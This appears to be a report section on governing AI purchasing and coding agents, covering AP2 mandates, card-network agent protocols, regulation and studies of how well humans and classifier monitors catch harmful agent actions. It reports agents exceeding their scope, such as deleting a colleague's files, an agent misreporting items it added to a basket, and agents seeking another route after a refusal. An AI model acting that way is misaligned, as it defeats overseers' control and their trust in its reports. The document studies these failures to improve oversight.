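Card payments have so far been designed for a person clicking "buy". Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, replaces the click with a mandate, a signed digital document that shows what the agent may buy and how it may pay. The first version concentrated on card payments made while the user was present. Version 0.2 also covers purchases made while the user is absent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, now hosts the standardisation work.

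AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent is authorised to buy particular goods. The payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. These companies include the credential provider, which supplies the card or other payment details.

When the user is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The merchant prepares the order and signs it, which commits the merchant to the goods and price.
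2. The agent sends the order and the proposed payment to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app.
3. The user sees the exact goods and total, and signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases the payment details.
5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the order it signed, and takes the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

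AP2 bars the trusted surface from using a language model. A model could misdescribe the order to the user, and the signature would then prove very little. AP2 also requires every check on a mandate to run in deterministic code, because the shopping agent could be an attacker.

When the user will be absent for the purchase, they sign "open" mandates, which contain conditions, because the final order doesn't exist yet. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The agent must first repeat back its understanding of the request. The user then confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the open mandates.

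According to AP2, the user then leaves and the agent shops alone. When it finds suitable tickets, it uses its own digital key to sign "closed" mandates for that specific order. It presents these with the open mandates so that the merchant and the payment companies can check the order against the user's conditions.

Suppose the agent finds two tickets at $470 each, with a $45 booking fee. The $985 total is within the budget. It is harder to check whether the seats are "close to the main stage", because "close" is open-textured. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition, but each one needs a unique name, a fixed format and a procedure for checking it. In practice, somebody has to turn "close" into something like "blocks A to C" before the user signs. Two tickets in block D would then fail the check, even if they were half the price.

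A merchant who can't tell whether an order fits the user's request can ask the user to return and confirm it or supply more details. This is useful when the user hasn't specified an exact product. It also lets the merchant, an outside party, trigger escalation, much as German taxpayers can ask for an official.

An open mandate carries several limits:

- **Purpose.** The checkout mandate sets conditions on what the agent may buy.
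- **Money.** The payment mandate can set a budget and restrict which cards or accounts the agent may use.
- **Time.** AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.
- **Agent.** The mandate contains the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it.
- **Link.** The payment mandate contains a code computed from the checkout mandate, so nobody can attach the budget to a different shopping request.

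Authorizing a shopping agent under AP2 is close to a Delaware board's resolution on issuing shares, because the agent chooses the merchant, the time and the exact price within fixed limits. The agent can't pass its authority on. That may change, because AP2 treats delegation between shopping agents as possible but outside the current version.

One of the protections seems weak. To stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this obligation falls on the shopping agent, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a possible attacker. A careful credential provider should keep its own record of used mandates.

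A signed mandate may also be weaker evidence of the user's consent than it appears. AP2 allows the merchant and payment companies to trust a list of agent providers and accept a provider's key in place of the user's. The signature then shows only that the company running the agent vouches for the user's consent. If the user later denies agreeing to buy the tickets, that company's records become the main evidence.

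A mandate also doesn't determine who bears the loss. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks settle accountability, but it leaves the dispute procedure to others. The mandates and receipts can show that a user authorised two tickets in blocks A to C and that the agent bought two in block D, but not whether the user, the agent's developer or the merchant should pay for the mistake.

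The purchasing company would need further controls. AP2 has a single "user", with no manager, finance director or board. If an employee signs a mandate for £80,000 of laptops, the supplier can check the signature but not whether the employee had authority to commit the company. The company would still need to keep its own running totals across mandates.

### Visa and Mastercard

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, mainly identifies the agent. The agent signs its requests to a merchant's website so the merchant can tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot. A separate part of Visa's system replaces the card number with a token (a substitute number) and lets the cardholder set spending limits and conditions on the token's use.

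Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives each agent its own tokens. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2 because it links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase in one signed record.

The difference matters most when an approved agent buys the wrong thing. If a cardholder asks for four laptops and the agent orders 40, a signature that only identifies the agent would show the merchant that the order came from a genuine shopping agent, but a record of the instructions could show the mistake.

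### What governments ask for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data in advance, give agents their own identities, allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved, and define checkpoints that require human approval. The suggested checkpoints include high-stakes decisions, irreversible acts such as payments and permanent deletion, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent.

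The last of these has no equivalent in a typical schedule of delegated authority. Suppose the purchasing agent normally buys from suppliers within 100 miles, then chooses one overseas. The order may be within every limit, but a program could flag it by comparing it with past orders. The company would have to decide how unusual an order must be before somebody looks at it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will impose a binding duty on developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such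 as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each act. The main exception concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows some exceptions in policing and border control. Software can check that two different people have confirmed a match, just as it can apply the University of Dundee's AND rule, but it can't check whether the second person looked at the face or just agreed with the first.

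Most purchasing agents won't be high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 won't apply to them. An agent that rejects job applicants probably will be high-risk, even if it never spends money.

### How the practices match the legal models

The table compares these practices with four features of the legal models. A practice has a named act if it identifies particular acts that need approval or authorisation, and a numerical limit if it can cap a commitment. A personal decision is one that a human has to make. The last column shows whether the practice records who answers for the act.

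| Practice | Named act | Numerical limit | Personal decision | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Yes | No | Yes, the current user | No |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Yes | No, it only counts blocked acts | Only for ask rules, some special cases and repeated blocks | No |
| ChatGPT agent at launch | Yes | No | Yes, the current user | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | In examples | No | When the model is in doubt | No |
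| AgentCore Policy | Yes | Yes, if the company writes one | No | No |
| Entra Agent ID | No | No | No | Yes, a sponsor within the company |
| Agent2Agent's "input-required" | No | No | No, another agent may answer | No |
| AP2, user present | Yes, the exact order | Yes, the exact total | Yes, for each order | No, only evidence |
| AP2, user absent | Yes, by conditions | Yes, a budget | Yes, in advance | No, only evidence |
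| Singapore's framework | Yes | Left to the organisation | Yes, at checkpoints | Yes |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Remote identification | No | Two people for remote identification | Other articles assign duties |

Eight of the nine products, specifications and protocols record no accountable person, which is the most common omission. Six have no numerical limit on commitments. Under *Moffatt* and the law on non-delegable duties, liability still usually falls on the organisation that used the agent. But a supplier or an injured customer may have to work out which organisation that was, particularly if several companies' agents took part.

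Unlike the decisions in a schedule of delegated authority, the personal decisions in the table nearly always belong to whoever is using the agent. Under NHSBSA's scheme, a £200,000 contract goes to one official and a £2 million contract to another. None of the nine comes with such a ranking, so a company that wants a large order to go to its finance director has to set up that routing itself.

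## Does human approval catch the errors it is meant to catch?

Suppose the company's routing sends a request for £80,000 of laptops to the right manager. The escalation rule has worked, but it protects the company only if the manager notices what is wrong with a bad order and refuses it in time. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from programmers approving commands, with a few experiments on office work and everyday errands.

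### How often people say yes

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

To find out whether people notice bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

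The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. But the gap is so large that even a good deal of bias wouldn't change the conclusion.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored passwords. The command they missed most often, at 64.7%, ran a script that sent data to an outside server, even though the game displayed the script just above the prompt. Players also refused many harmless commands, and 45% blocked a routine deletion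 of old build files.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players were warned to look for them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones and had no warning. That probably explains much of the difference between the two-thirds catch rate in the game and the one-in-seven rate in Anthropic's test. Real work is closer to Anthropic's test, so the game's miss rate of a third is likely too optimistic.

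Psychologists were writing about automation bias in the 1990s, after studying pilots who relied too heavily on cockpit computers.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same research, the share passes 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests a less comforting explanation, that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. Both explanations may be true.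 Interrupting works only if the user is watching, and a deletion can finish before anyone reacts.

Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

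### What the reviewer sees

A better approval prompt helps people catch errors. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals the problem.

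Each volunteer saw one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

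Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising the information is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the third, a new display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than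 before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found in an experiment that cutting the number of prompts did not make people stricter. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the task, such as buying $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages.

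People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions. A second group answered only ten prompts, including all seven actions, because a model handled the rest. This group blocked 53.9%. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", but when the agent asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it two times in three.

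The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up. These approvals may also not all have been errors. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, and they are spending their own money. An employee who approves an extra purchase is spending the employer's money, so a company has more reason to worry about the same behaviour.

### Can a model do the reviewing?

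Anthropic's classifier did much better than its testers on clearly dangerous commands. It did less well on 52 real actions that employees had refused or that Anthropic had later flagged, missing 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not cover overwriting the shared history.

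*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by giving three coding agents tasks with incomplete instructions and recording what each agent's automatic checker let through. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

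Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so a checker could hardly have known about it. Stronger models did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the checkers missed only 8–26% of those 132 actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the same sentence in their instructions, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A company that wants fewer bad requests should therefore start by telling the agent whose files, which suppliers and which budget it may use.

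Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents perform 2,000 acts a day, of which 2 are harmful. An escalation rule flags 90% of the harmful acts and 5% of the harmless ones. Each day the reviewer receives:

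(0.90 × 2) + (0.05 × 1,998) = 1.8 + 99.9 ≈ 102 cases

Reviewing all 102 requests at three minutes each takes about five hours, and fewer than 2 of them should be refused. A reviewer who approves everything will be right more than 98% of the time, which is poor training for noticing one of those few.

If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%, the reviewer receives about 12 cases, which take 35 minutes to review, and roughly one in seven is harmful. The rule still catches the same number of harmful acts.

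Anthropic's classifier shows a similar trade-off, with real error rates. Its first stage makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking. Its second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. The table applies both to the same 2,000 acts, on the assumption that a person reviews everything flagged:

| Rule | Harmful acts flagged | Harmless acts flagged | Review time | Share of cases that are harmful |
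|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 1.8 | 99.9 | 5 hours 5 minutes | 1.8% |
| 90% caught, 0.5% false alarms | 1.8 | 10.0 | 35 minutes | 15% |
| Anthropic's first stage (93.4%, 8.5%) | 1.9 | 169.8 | 8 hours 35 minutes | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's two stages (83%, 0.4%) | 1.7 | 8.0 | 29 minutes | 17% |

The second stage saves the reviewer eight hours a day but lets through one extra harmful act about every five days. The reviewer would make up for this by catching at least an eighth more of the harmful cases they read, for example 45% instead of 40%. That seems likely with 10 cases to read instead of 172, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped noticing.

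### When is a question worth asking?

The rule for reviewing triage decisions compared the cost of a review, *c*, with the payments the review would save. A fuller version counts all the harm that a bad act would do, *H*. A review then avoids expected harm of *p* × *d* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that a flagged act is harmful and *d* is again the share of harmful acts that the reviewer catches.

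The fuller version also adds two costs, which matter more when the reviewer sees mostly harmless requests. The delay costs *w*, and the reviewer will wrongly refuse some share *f* of the harmless acts, each worth *B* to the company. Escalation pays when:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose three minutes of a manager's time costs £2, the delay costs £3 and a wrongly refused order costs £10. Suppose also that the manager does as well as Hossain and colleagues' best group, catching 76% of harmful requests and refusing 14% of harmless ones. Under the rule with 5% false alarms, a review is worthwhile if a harmful order would cost the company more than about £480. With 0.5% false alarms, the threshold falls to about £54.

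If the manager is tired and catches only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the figure under the first rule rises to about £5,650, even if the manager no longer refuses any harmless orders. Asking for approval may therefore stop being worth the money as the manager tires over the day.

### Making better use of the reviewer

The formula favours asking for approval of fewer, more serious acts. A purchasing manager could stop reviewing routine toner orders but still review changed bank details, exclusive deals and safety equipment from new suppliers. A harmful act could still fall below the new threshold, so the company should keep its numerical limits for everything the manager no longer reviews.

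Another option is to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. They may reject many plans because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, but they are evidently reading the plans. A plan is also easier to change before the work starts. But an agent can depart from an approved plan, as the agent with the invoice rows did, so the policy engine still has to compare each act with the plan.

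Long tasks may need checks in the middle. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed that people who find an error at the end search the agent's steps from the beginning, correct the first mistake and wait for the agent to redo the rest. Checking every step avoids this but takes too long. Their model chooses checkpoints that minimise total expected time, based on how reliable each step is and how long checking and redoing it take. In a test with 48 people on simulated tasks, these checkpoints reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

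Making acts reversible reduces *H*, so it helps even if the reviewer misses the error. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where possible. A file system can also hold an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, so that deleting a file with a backup doesn't look as risky as deleting the only copy.

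For reversible acts, a company can check a sample afterwards, as the Court of Appeal accepted for routine litigation work in *Mazur*. But sampling will miss most rare mistakes. If 2 in every 2,000 acts are harmful, a random sample of 100 a day finds one about every ten days, and by then it may be too late to return the goods.

A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors the first one misses. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have caught 943, compared with 143 for the testers alone and 937 for the classifier alone. Two human reviewers who made independent mistakes at the testers' rate would catch about 25% between them, and fewer if both tired at the same time. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its test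 used obvious commands, so it is weak evidence about how well an expert would examine one important change.

Finally, the rule must cover cases where nobody replies. For most purchases the request should lapse, since a late order usually costs less than a bad one. In Anthropic's original design, an automated run ended if the classifier kept blocking it and there was nobody to ask. But refusing is not always safe. If a triage agent asks a nurse about a patient with chest pain and the nurse doesn't answer, it should treat the patient as urgent and alert someone else.

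Stating the scope and making acts reversible seem the best of these measures to start with, because neither depends on somebody staying alert. A company that still relies on a reviewer can measure *d* as Anthropic did, by occasionally putting a fake bad request in the queue. Without such a test, the log doesn't show whether a manager who approves every request has found them all acceptable or has stopped reading them.

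### When the approver only absorbs the blame

An approver who can't realistically catch errors may still be useful to the company as someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving complex automated systems and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

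The manager with 102 requests a day could easily end up in this position. Suppose they approve a fraudulent invoice late in the afternoon, and the company dismisses them for carelessness. The company would be punishing them for a mistake nearly anyone would have made, and the next manager would probably make it too. In Anthropic's test, about 95% of testers who had already seen 50 prompts approved the dangerous command.

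As the report.csv example shows, the manager can make a real decision only after seeing the limits the company set, the exact act, and the earlier steps that make it harmful. Those facts should come from the company's records, not from the agent. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

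Checking requests also takes time, and a company can calculate how much its approver has for each one. If the manager has one hour a day for approvals, 102 requests get 35 seconds each. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about that long with the best prompt and still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, and a supply contract takes longer to read than a prompt. Tomašev and colleagues relate this to span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI, the equivalent is the number of agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. A company that doubles its agents but keeps one approver changes the quality of every approval, even if the approval rule stays the same.

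The power to refuse is harder to measure. A junior employee may hesitate to overrule a system that is usually right, especially if a director is waiting for the result. Tomašev and colleagues use the aviation term "authority gradient" for large differences in experience and authority that discourage people from speaking up. The EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard the output and stop the system. This addresses part of the problem, but employees may still be afraid to use these powers.

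A refusal must also have an effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. If the manager refuses to buy from an unsafe supplier and the agent then places the same order through a reseller, the manager hasn't really decided anything. The policy engine should therefore record the result the manager refused, not just the agent's call, and send any later attempt at that result back to the manager.
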